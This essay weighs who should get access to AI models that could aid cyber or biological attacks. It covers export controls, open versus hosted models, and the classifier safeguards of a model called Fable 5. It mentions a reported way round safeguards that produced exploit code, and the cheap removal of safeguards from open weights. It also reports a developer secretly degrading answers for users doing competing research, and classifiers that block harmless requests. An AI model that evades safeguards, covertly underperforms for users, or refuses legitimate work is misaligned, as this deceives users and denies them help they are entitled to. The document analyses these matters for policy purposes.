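# Who should have access to munitions-grade AI, and how a democracy can balance free access against controls

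## What munitions-grade AI is and the ways access to it is granted

Munitions-grade AI refers to artificial intelligence models that can help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks enough that a state might control them as it controls arms. The term has no settled legal definition. It applies to some frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, though most people use those models for programming or office work. In June 2026 the United States temporarily required a licence before foreigners could use two such models, and in October China proposed its own export limits on AI technologies. The dispute over access is partly about facts, such as how much an attacker gains, and partly about what free speech, equal treatment and protection from harm a democracy owes its citizens.

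### Dual-use goods and munitions

A technology is dual-use when it serves both peaceful and harmful ends, often through the same ability. Export law defines the term more narrowly, as having both military and civilian uses, but this still covers many goods. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, list vehicles, aircraft, clothing and copying machines among the goods that both armies and civilians need. A government that blocked every such sale would have little foreign trade left. (Diffie and Landau worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with an interest in freer exports.) They also cite the Boeing 707, which carried passengers for the world's airlines in the 1960s and 1970s while its military derivatives served Western air forces as tankers and intelligence planes.

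Under export control, goods, software or know-how may go to foreigners, including those already inside the country, only with a state licence. The United States has two such systems: the State Department keeps the Munitions List, for arms, and the Commerce Department keeps the Commerce Control List, for dual-use items. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a report mandated by Congress, compared the two as they then stood. An item belonged on the Munitions List if it was "inherently military in character", whatever the buyer meant to do with it. The State Department had no deadline for deciding on a licence and could refuse one on very general grounds, and no court could review the decision. The Commerce Department had 120 days to decide and needed specific grounds for a refusal, and courts could review its decisions. It also had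 to consider whether the buyer could get much the same thing from another country, which the State Department could ignore.

Encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it, began on the Munitions List because in the years after the Second World War almost nobody except governments and armies bought it. Diffie and Landau point out that the legal category never matched the ordinary meaning of "munitions" and included many things that neither explode nor endanger anyone. When computers began exchanging data, businesses needed encryption too, and officials tried to separate civilian encryption from military encryption by strength. This failed because a system fit to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer looks exactly like one fit to protect a top-secret message. Under a 1992 deal, products with keys of up to 40 bits got quicker approval, at a time when a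 personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month. Each added bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes 2^16, or about 65,000, times as long to break. Companies disliked the expense of making separate versions for Americans and foreigners, so the export rule also kept strong encryption from Americans.

In November 1996 President Clinton (1996) took most commercial encryption off the Munitions List, describing it as dual-use, and the Commerce Department took over its export controls. The practical change was limited, because Clinton's order of the same day, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), suspended the duty to consider whether products were available abroad. Officials could therefore keep refusing licences for products that buyers could get elsewhere. The order also justified controlling encryption software by its "functional capacity" rather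 than any value it had as information, a distinction that also matters for AI models.

The main loosening of encryption controls came in January 2000. Under the new rules, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), companies could ship encryption of any strength to non-government buyers in all but sanctioned or embargoed countries, thirty days after submitting it for a technical review. In the 2000 fiscal year the government approved 842 licence applications for encryption and denied nine. Critics had meanwhile attacked the requirement to license published code as a prior restraint, a rule that blocks expression in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, had challenged the requirement in court.

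The history of encryption fits AI imperfectly. Encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, and the government stood to lose its ability to eavesdrop, but a model that writes attack code can do damage directly.

### The loose sense of "munition"

In June 2026 Bruce Schneier, a security specialist who favours publicly funded AI, wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) that the American government had classified Anthropic's model Fable as a "dangerous munition". The Berkman Klein Center's summary of the essay, *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026), changed the phrase to "dangerous weapon". Schneier was using "munition" loosely, because the Commerce Department had acted through a letter of 12 June under the law on dual-use exports and did not change the Munitions List. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by Mayer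 Brown, a law firm that advises companies on such rules, Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. The department later withdrew the requirement, as reported in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

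A tool meant for dual-use goods can therefore be as severe as arms control. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had often sent private letters of this type about sales of chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, but had never before sent one covering every foreign national.

AI models have no standing entry on the Commerce list either. A January 2025 rule would have added one for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which tightens controls on the chips that train and run advanced models. An older official term was "dual-use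 foundation models", which NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, used in a report on models with widely available weights.

Schneier's term refers to what a model can do, regardless of which lists it is on. The ability that led to the June letter was finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mayer Brown reports that an American company had warned officials of a way round the models' safeguards, which make a model refuse or divert dangerous requests. Anyone who got past them could have the model identify "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the defenders, and write working code to exploit them. Anthropic, which sells access to the models, answered that the flaws at issue were minor and that other companies' models could find them too. The ability is dual-use in the strict sense, since it can also be used for defence. Schneier reports that organisations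 with early access to Mythos used it to find and patch many vulnerabilities in their own software.

Help with biological and chemical weapons is the other ability that makes a model munitions-grade, and Fable 5 is again an example. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that Anthropic set the model to block answers in high-risk areas of biology as well as cybersecurity, and to pass most such requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, for fear that free use of the stronger model would make bioweapons easier to develop. Nolan gives no measurement, however, of how much the model could add to what a trained biologist already knows. The Bureau of Industry and Security includes a broader worry, help with "more effective weapons of mass destruction", among its reasons for limiting access to chips.

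Whether a model reaches munitions grade also depends on its harness, the ordinary software that connects it to the user and to tools such as web search. Schneier cites a Prague company that used a smaller, cheaper model in a more elaborate harness to match the Anthropic security results that outsiders could verify. Schneier thinks Fable was new mainly because it needed a less elaborate harness and less expertise from the user. Schneier assumes that rival frontier models trail by a few months at most, and freely downloadable ones by less than a year. If so, releasing any one model is less dangerous than its abilities suggest, because attackers have other means. The danger a release adds beyond what existing tools and knowledge already allow is usually called marginal risk.

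### Four levels of access

A developer can keep a model to itself, hand it over completely, or stop at one of two points in between.

| Level | Who can use the model | Who can watch the use | Can access be withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff only | Employees with permission | The developer | Yes |
| Vetted access | People or organisations that the developer or a government has checked | The developer, when the model runs on its servers | Yes, user by user |
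| Hosted service for the public, with safeguards | Anyone who can open an account | The developer | Yes, for one user or for all |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Only whoever runs the copy | No |

At the staff-only level, outsiders may not know a model exists. The public learned of Mythos through a data leak in March 2026, as Nolan recounts, and Anthropic announced it in April. The state can control access even at this level, since the June letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

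Vetted access gives people or organisations that have passed a check fuller use of a model. Anthropic gave selected defenders of computer systems this kind of access to Mythos under a programme called Project Glasswing. The government can also choose who gets access. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence rule for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown notes that on the same day another developer, at the government's request, limited its new models to a small group whose names it had shared with officials.

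Fable 5 reached the public through hosted access, meaning it runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor, limit or cut off its use. Anthropic said at the launch that at least 95% of sessions ran without any request going to the weaker model, and acknowledged that the safeguards would block some harmless questions. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, stresses that users send requests and receive replies but the weights never leave the company. A rival can still copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which involves sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Cutting off the rival's account afterwards does not remove those abilities from the rival's model.

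Open weights are published for anyone to download, and the developer cannot recall them. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma explain in *Open-Access AI* (2024) that users can retrain such a model for their own purposes, which may include removing its safeguards. They put the cost for a determined attacker at under $200, and mention "badLlama", a version of Meta's Llama model with all the original safeguards removed. They also warn against calling these models open source. Meta withheld the data used to train Llama, so outsiders could adjust the model but not rebuild it, and Llama's licence excluded some users and uses.

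A copy of an open model runs on somebody else's machine, so the developer can't see how it is used. *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on access to AI systems, lists this among the motives for keeping weights closed, along with the developer's inability to intervene or revoke access. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) treats the same independence as a military advantage, because armed forces can run and inspect an open model on their own computers and no vendor can dictate which lines of inquiry they may follow.

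Governments disagree about which of these levels to control. The American letter of June treated remote use of a hosted model as an export. China's proposal of October would restrict the deployment abroad of models that contain listed technology, but not their use through an application programming interface, the usual way for one program to call a hosted model, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The proposal covers 23 AI technologies, and the commerce ministry justified the AI controls partly by the danger of AI-generated malicious code, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open source and published papers.

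### Three meanings of "shared equally"

People who want AI shared equally may want everyone to have the same tool, live under the same rules, or have the same protection from harm. These goals can conflict, for example when a model can find flaws in the software that hospitals use for patient records and infusion pumps.

If everyone gets the same tool, it goes to a university hospital with a security team, a rural clinic with one part-time technician, and a gang that extorts money from hospitals. The clinic may well end up less safe, because the gang could find a flaw in an afternoon while the clinic took months to install the repair. If everyone is under the same rules, any organisation might apply for the model by proving that its staff can use it securely. The clinic could fail that test even though it applies to everyone. A developer who cared most about equal protection might give the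 model first to the company that makes the hospitals' software, so that a repair could reach every hospital before anyone else looked for the flaw. Patients at the clinic would gain most from that, but the company would have a tool that the clinic could not get.

The same difficulty arose in June. The licence rule treated users differently by nationality, which is unequal on its face. When Anthropic shut the models off for everyone, users were equal again only in the sense that none of them had access.

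There are four competing positions on how far access should extend. Advocates of open release would give everyone the model's weights, so that no company or government could take the model back. Others want a single hosted service that is open to everyone on the same terms and blocks dangerous uses no matter who asks. Supporters of vetting would let vetted defenders and researchers do things with a model that the public cannot. Supporters of state restriction would have governments license the technology or deny it to everyone. Some of them argue that a nation-state must hold a monopoly on the use of force, an argument Noahpinion discusses in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*

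## The case for giving everyone the model itself

The idea of giving everyone a model's weights comes from the free software movement, which set out in 1984 to write GNU, an operating system that its users would control. The movement also has the strictest existing rule of equal access. According to the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, a program is free only if people may run it for any purpose, study and change it, pass on copies, and publish their own versions. Any person or organisation may run it without telling the developer why. If a developer puts any of these freedoms "off limits to some users", the program is nonfree.

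The Open Source Initiative, which approves licences as open source, has a similar rule with a more practical purpose. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) forbids a licence to discriminate against any person or group (clause 5) or any field of use, such as business or genetic research (clause 6). The official reason for clause 5 is that a project gains most when the widest range of people can contribute. Clause 6 exists mainly to stop licences that shut out commercial users. Neither body makes an exception for export law. A licence may warn users about such law, but may not make obeying it a condition of using the program.

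In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, the movement's founder, Richard Stallman, defends the rule even where a user's purpose is vile. Criminal law still applies to anyone who uses free software to commit fraud. A licence that banned torture would achieve nothing, because the state enforces licences and a state that tortures would ignore this one. People also disagree about what is wrong. If every author wrote their own moral rules into a licence, an operating system built from hundreds of programs would come with hundreds of sets of rules, and users couldn't rely on it for anything. Stallman thinks developers have no right to such power in any case, and compares it to selling pens with conditions about what the buyer may write.

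The comparison with pens is weak for munitions-grade AI, because a pen doesn't help its owner write an exploit. The rest of the argument is about licences, not about what a legislature may forbid. The free software movement also doesn't demand publication. The GNU Project's *Free Software Is Even More Important Now* holds that someone who writes a program and keeps it private wrongs nobody, and Stallman accepts that developers may leave out features they disapprove of. A laboratory could therefore follow the free software rule without ever releasing a munitions-grade model. Advocates who think it should release one have to show what people gain by holding the weights.

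### Privacy and independence

Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation to train activists in AI tools, argues for open models on privacy grounds in the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*. Gladstein's example, from November 2026, is a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who has one night to plan a protest and nobody to help her. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her questions go to a company's servers, where the company can read them, a government can demand them, and a spy or a disloyal employee can steal them. If she runs an open model on her own laptop, no company has a record to hand over. She may also be unable to pay for ChatGPT or Claude, because the companies generally want a credit card from a bank they trust, which Gladstein says excludes billions of people.

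This is a strong argument against relying on vetting alone. A dissident can't apply for vetted access without telling someone who she is, which is the fact she most needs to hide. The argument is weaker support for releasing munitions-grade models, because planning a protest takes no skill at breaking into computers and a much less dangerous model would do. Activists may need that skill for some security work, such as checking whether the police have put spyware on a phone. Gladstein concedes that local AI is still at an early stage, and that models small enough for a phone can't run the assistants activists need. A local model also doesn't protect an activist if the police take her laptop.

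People who run models at home share some of dissidents' reasons, though most are not dissidents. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own machines. They collected about 52,500 posts and 731,600 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to group the posts by topic, and analysed 134 of the most discussed posts by hand.

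Members wanted a model that would not change without warning, and one reported that an unannounced update to a hosted model had broken a working system. Another, who used models in therapy, ran them locally to protect patients. Some liked being able to experiment without being charged for each use. One calculated that a job of 8 billion tokens (word fragments) had cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest hosted service. Members also resented safeguards, which one likened to "a dull knife that can't cut", and many used versions with the refusals removed, for anything from horror stories to erotic role-play.

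These people had already chosen local models, so the study can help explain their reasons but not how widely the public shares them. Few of those reasons require munitions-grade capability. Members also admitted that open models were hard to install and generally less capable than hosted ones. Whether running a model locally saved money depended on the job. One member estimated that an Apple computer would have to run constantly at full speed for six years before it became cheaper than using OpenAI's models.

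### Power, and the ability to switch a model off

Privacy matters to each user separately, but concentrated power also affects people who never use AI. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy think tank, considers the prevention of such concentration the clearest argument for open models, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, grants that advanced AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and understands why people want to centralise access. Konwinski still thinks it a mistake, because a handful of private companies would then decide who can work at the frontier and which research they may do. (Konwinski co-founded Databricks, which sells access to open models.)

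In June 2026 Andrew Ng, a former leader of Google's AI research who now teaches the subject and invests in AI companies, pointed to two displays of this kind of power within a fortnight. In the first, Anthropic restricted the use of Fable 5 for building competing language models, and at first secretly weakened the model's answers for users it detected doing such research. After protests, Anthropic kept the restriction but told users when it applied. The second was the government's licence rule and the shutdown that followed.

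Ng expected businesses and governments to respond by seeking AI that nobody else could shut off, and so to invest more in open models, much as American limits on chip sales had pushed China to build up its own chip industry. Ng still thought Anthropic's limits on hacking and bioweapons were well justified, but objected to a company using safety as a reason to hold back its competitors, and to a government that could cut off its allies without notice.

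A downloaded copy keeps working whatever its maker or any government decides, but the supply of new models is less secure. A few companies, most of them Chinese, produce the strongest open models, and any of them could stop publishing, by choice or on a government's orders. A downloaded copy also doesn't improve by itself. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a hospital that relied on a two-year-old copy would face attackers with much better tools. Countries that turn to open models to escape American control may end up depending on Chinese companies for new releases.

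### Competition and the industry letter

Twenty-five companies and associations signed the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July 2026. Nvidia published it, and a later copy from Microsoft (2026) has about 270 signatories. They argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They also argue that competition then spreads from model developers to chips, cloud services and applications, and that customers are not tied to one supplier. The signatories think a country gains most from AI when its factories, hospitals, farms and schools use it. They want the government to widen access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

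Most of them stand to profit. Nvidia and AMD sell chips that run open models, Dell sells the servers, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that would save money by using open models, and Mistral publishes open weights. Anthropic is on neither list. OpenAI and Google joined the longer one, although both keep their most capable models closed.

The signatories never say how capable a published model should be. They expect customers to reserve "frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems", which customers could do even if frontier models stayed closed. Their closest argument for releasing munitions-grade models is that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have. That claim depends on the evidence about misuse and defence.

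Open models compete well enough with closed ones that developers with a free choice often pick them for routine work. In mid-July 2026, the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The ranking covers only traffic through OpenRouter, and many large customers buy directly from a laboratory.

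Dean Ball thinks this competition will end badly. Ball advised the White House on AI and by July 2026 was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which sells access to closed models. In a post of 17 July, which onusoz (2026) reproduces in full, Ball called open models "inherently decelerationist" because they deter further investment in AI. A company that spends billions on training is unlikely to recover the money if customers can get something nearly as good free. Ball thought the state might end up paying instead and providing AI as "digital public infrastructure", and called this "full AI communism". As evidence, Ball recalled that supporters of fast AI progress had lobbied the White House for a federal data centre costing at least ten billion dollars, so that start-ups could train models at a subsidy and then give them away.

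Ball had once stressed the opposite effect. In *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?*, a Hyperdimensional essay from Biden's presidency, he defended open-source AI as essential, arguing that technology improves lives mainly by spreading. The two views are compatible if open models spread existing technology faster but delay new technology.

Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, replied that a product can be cheap and common without the state providing it. Linux, a free operating system, became the basis of Android and of much of the cloud business, and companies make money from what they build around it. Stout also argued that free substitutes are little threat to investment if customers continue to pay for frontier models, and that if customers switch, the frontier models were not worth the extra price.

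Linux is an imperfect parallel because thousands of programmers could each add a little to it, whereas a frontier model needs a very large outlay before there is anything to share. Price is also a poor test of value here, because a developer may be unable to charge for useful work if rivals can offer it for nothing. This is the usual argument for publicly funding basic research. Ball's worry about investment is therefore reasonable, but it doesn't mean the state must take over.

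Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that prompted Ball's post, has found another way to pay for open models. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it launched a model called Kimi K3, because demand had used up its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the customers Moonshot could not, and Moonshot can charge those companies. Willison (2026) found that under K3's licence, a business that hosts models for others and has more than $20 million in yearly revenue must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. The newsletter Interconnected notes that almost every cloud platform that resells models is over that limit.

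A private company can publish a strong model and still hope to earn money from it, but only by giving up some of the equal access that free software was meant to provide. Moonshot sets different terms for one line of business, which the Open Source Definition forbids, and it calls K3 "open weight" instead of open source.

### Who can use a download

Kimi K3 is also a good test of the objection that letting everyone download a model doesn't make everyone equally able to use it. The model consists of 2.8 trillion numbers, and the file Moonshot published on 27 July takes up 1.56 terabytes. A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold about a fiftieth of it. According to Moonshot AI's model card, the model uses 104 billion of the numbers for any one token, but the selection changes from token to token, so a computer needs access to all 2.8 trillion. AMD describes a way to spread them across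 eight of its data-centre chips. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 chips or more to serve the model efficiently.

People with less equipment can run smaller models, but these are less capable. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and signed the industry letter, compared models' scores on the Artificial Analysis index, a combined measure of ability. The best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip scored twenty-three below. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, the most common complaint about open models was the cost of computing, which 27% named.

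Advocates can answer that users don't have to own the machines. When K3's weights came out, Willison counted seven companies that already offered it through OpenRouter, mostly at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. If one host turns a customer away, the customer can try another, which is impossible with a model that only its developer runs. But anyone who rents K3 still sends their questions to someone else's computer. Gladstein's dissident has to choose between running a weak model privately and renting a strong one, while a bank with its own servers can run the strong one privately.

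Openness also spreads use of a model more widely than control over it. Lee and colleagues cite a finding by Seger and others that most releases do not share out the profits from AI or the decisions about how it develops. They also cite an argument by Widder and others that even the most open releases leave research to people with data-centre-scale computing. Secrecy about training limits control further. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, including Llama, and found that none came with the full account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative asks of open-source AI.

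Hosted access is no more equal than published weights. Its users have no more say over profits or development, and they can't alter the model or move it elsewhere. A university with a modest budget benefits from weights it can study and adapt, even if a large company benefits more. But publishing weights doesn't change who pays for training or who makes the decisions, and both would have to change to bring AI under common control.

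### No way to take it back

The industry letter admits that developers lose control of a model's weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The free software movement makes this permanence deliberate. The GNU Project insists that users keep their freedoms irrevocably as long as they do nothing wrong, because a developer who could withdraw those freedoms would still be in charge. That principle carries little danger for a text editor, but if a laboratory learns after publishing a model that it can help design a pathogen, the laboratory can only warn people.

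Advocates reply that attackers will get similar abilities elsewhere, so a ban mostly hurts honest users. Members of r/LocalLLaMA argued this way, and added that banning downloads from trusted sites would drive people to a black market where files might be unsafe. The argument holds only if the marginal risk is small. Ball accepted that assumption for K3, writing that models of its level made the world "a bit more dangerous" but not noticeably so. Ball might have been content to see such models published, but expected later ones to be dangerous enough for people to notice. If that is right, the case for open weights gets weaker as models improve, and no single policy will suit all of them.

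Because a release is permanent, it also affects who gets to decide. Some forum members welcomed open releases because a legislature can't control what people already have, which makes later laws pointless. Ball suspected that many supporters like open weights for the same reason. People who distrust their government may see this as an advantage, and for the dissident it plainly is one. In a democracy, though, it is hard to reconcile with the argument about concentrated power. Konwinski objects that a few companies decide what everyone else may do with AI, but a company that publishes munitions-grade weights also makes a decision for everyone, and voters can't reverse it. Requiring a public decision before each release would solve that problem, but it would let the state approve or block releases in advance, which many advocates, especially those who regard code as speech, want even less.

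## The case for one service open to all, with dangerous uses blocked

A developer can open a model to everyone without publishing its weights. It can run the model on its own servers, let anyone open an account on the same terms, and block particular uses no matter who asks. A professor of microbiology and an anonymous stranger who send the same question about a pathogen get the same treatment. If a safeguard turns out to be too weak or too strict, the developer can change it for every user at once. It can't do that after people have downloaded the weights.

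Dean Ball argued for wide access with safeguards in *What Should Be Done*, published in Hyperdimensional on 26 June 2026. At the time, Fable 5 had been unavailable for two weeks, and OpenAI had just limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of companies at the government's request. Ball did not yet work for OpenAI, but he had announced eight days earlier, in *That Untravell'd World*, that he would join the company.

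### Why a republic might need wide access

Ball thinks bad outcomes are more likely if only a few people can use frontier AI, because those few already hold the most economic and political power, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*. Access fit that description on the day of the essay. The government let more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, use Mythos 5 again while the public still had neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. In Mowshowitz's summary, Ball concludes that restricted access to frontier AI is fundamentally incompatible with a democratic republic.

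In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (2026), Michael Dickens, who wants a pause in frontier AI development, explains why concentrated access might threaten freedom. Coups and dictatorships are less of a danger while power is fairly evenly spread, and today the most powerful person in the world has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful. Superintelligent AI could change that, and people would then keep their civil liberties only if whoever controlled the AI allowed it. Giving everyone their own AI might keep power balanced, but Dickens warns that it would also make catastrophes from competition more likely. His argument is about superintelligence, so it applies only partly to a model like Fable 5.

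The argument for open access is stronger for a model's general abilities than for its munitions-grade ones. A small firm or campaign group that can't use a frontier model for programming and research will fall behind larger rivals that can. But few citizens lose political power because they can't write exploits. Blocking dangerous uses keeps the general abilities available to everyone, whereas the June shutdown removed them along with the munitions-grade ones.

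In Mowshowitz's summary, Ball also thinks the only way to solve these models' problems, or to gain their benefits, is to release them widely, probably with safeguards that are too strict at first and that developers then adjust. Anthropic had done something similar with Mythos. It gave the model to a handful of organisations in April because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough, then released a public version less than three months later (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). But developers will hear more about safeguards that are too strict than about ones that are too loose, because a chemist will complain about a blocked harmless question, while someone who gets dangerous help will keep quiet. A developer that listened only to complaints would loosen its safeguards too far.

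The essay's economic argument, which Willison (2026) reproduces, is that laboratories recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay leaves them less time to do it. Ball adds that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred companies chosen by the government. He expected the government's approach to break the AI industry within three to six months, but Fable 5 returned on 1 July, too soon to test the forecast. The same worry about revenue led Ball to attack open models three weeks later. The need to recover training costs is a good reason to let developers sell widely, but a laboratory might also recover them from thousands of vetted businesses, so it doesn't follow that everyone should have access.

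### Regulating the laboratory

If the developer decides which uses to block, someone has to check the developer. Ball wants the law to regulate the laboratory as an organisation rather than require approval for each model. He complained that under the June approval system, not even the administration knew what a company had to do to get a model cleared. The Foundation for American Innovation, where he is a fellow, also published the passage containing this complaint.

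The idea of regulating AI developers is older than the June dispute. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares it with laws that regulate models and laws that regulate their uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to large developers, whatever the model or use. Supporters of use-based laws say these leave developers free to experiment without licences or detailed technical standards. A developer could block dangerous uses of its own service under any of these systems.

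In SmarterX's account of the plan, Congress would adopt as federal law the state requirements that laboratories publish safety frameworks. Private auditors would then check whether each laboratory follows its own framework and review how it governs the use of AI to build better AI. The government would certify the auditors, much as it licenses accountants, but would not carry out the reviews. One advantage is that the rules need not change with every new model. By contrast, thresholds based on the computing power used in training stopped working well once developers could get the same ability from less computing.

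Such an auditor can check whether a laboratory kept its promises, but not whether it promised enough. Ball responds, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that political institutions should decide "how safe is safe enough" and technical bodies under government oversight should work out how to measure it. Paul Roetzer, who runs SmarterX, doubts that enough people could do the audits. Roetzer guesses that the United States has about 500 top AI researchers, and the laboratories pay heavily to keep them. Mowshowitz, who wants stronger regulation, considers the plan a reasonable start but "the least you can do", and expects that access to the very best models will still need some limits.

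### How Fable 5 sorted requests

Anthropic put the idea of a restricted service for everyone into practice with Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to its launch post, separate AI systems called classifiers check each request for signs of misuse, including attempts to get round the safeguards. If they flag a request as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5, and the user gets a notice of the switch. Anthropic chose this over a plain refusal because Opus 4.8 can still help with many of these requests.

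The cybersecurity classifiers cover writing exploits and other steps in an attack, such as reconnaissance. For biology, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons, but it was no longer sure this was enough and sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. One reason was a test on adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models did this better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus, but shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict, so the test is far from showing that the models could design one.

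Anthropic said it blocked distillation for safety too, because a rival could copy Fable 5's abilities into another model and release that model without safeguards. The block also protects Anthropic's sales.

Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions affected is an average across all users. A tax adviser might never notice the restrictions, while a molecular biologist could meet them nearly every day. The rule applied equally to everyone using Fable 5, but Anthropic's own scientists could use the stronger model, Mythos 5. According to the launch post, the company's protein designers used it to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and nine of the fourteen proteins they worked on yielded strong drug candidates. Anthropic was describing its own product, but if those results are even roughly right, outside scientists lost a valuable tool.

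Some of the blocked work had nothing to do with weapons. In *Anthropic Released Fable 5*, Exploring ChatGPT reports asking the model to summarise Anthropic's public announcement and getting an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. Ball (2026) writes in *Leviathan Waking* that users liked Fable 5 but broadly thought its safeguards "far too strict". Anthropic promised to narrow the classifiers. Its 5% figure combines correct and mistaken flags, so it doesn't show how often the classifiers were wrong.

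The promise to notify users did not at first cover the limit that Andrew Ng criticised. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 gave worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI, and that Anthropic told users about this only after protests. The secrecy itself did harm, because a researcher who unknowingly gets a poor answer may abandon a good idea or publish a mistake, while someone who knows about a block can use another tool. Anthropic told users openly about its limits on help with weapons, even though the case for secrecy would be strongest there, since people don't try to get round a limit they haven't noticed.

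Anthropic kept the division between public and restricted models when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. It adjusted the safeguards, added privacy protections for business customers and kept Mythos 5.1 limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### What a small error rate does

If attackers are rare, even an accurate filter will block more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its filter blocks 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It would block 95 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones.

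| | Malicious requests | Legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Let through | 5 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

Only about one flagged request in 106 is malicious. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the service does after a flag. Closing the account each time would shut out about 105 honest customers for each attacker, assuming every request came from a different person. If a weaker model answers flagged requests instead, as in Anthropic's method, those customers get somewhat worse answers and perhaps lose some time. This makes a strict filter easier to justify, at least for people whose work the weaker model can handle.

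A filter that wrongly flags only 1% of legitimate requests can still make the service nearly useless to one profession, even if its rules never mention that profession. Suppose security staff send 20,000 of the legitimate requests and receive 9,000 of the wrongful flags. The filter then wrongly flags 45% of their requests, compared with about 0.1% of everyone else's.

The filter also lets five malicious requests through, and an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who made twenty would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts are not independent, and a developer can close an account that keeps setting off the filter. But the developer has to keep records of what people ask in order to notice the pattern.

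### Monitoring every user

With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from customers who use the models through another company. It said the records would help it catch attacks spread over many requests and reduce mistaken flags. It also promised not to train models on the records, to log each time a person viewed them, and to delete them after 30 days in almost all cases.

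These promises limit what Anthropic's staff may do with the records, but a government can still demand any that exist. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, written for companies that buy such services, warned that safety monitoring had moved close to "potential government visibility". Law firms, hospitals and dissidents have reason to worry about that. Limits on use let people avoid proving who they are, but the developer has to inspect everyone's requests. A service that checked requests automatically and kept nothing would protect privacy better, but it would miss attacks that look harmless one request at a time.

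### Private power and imperfect filters

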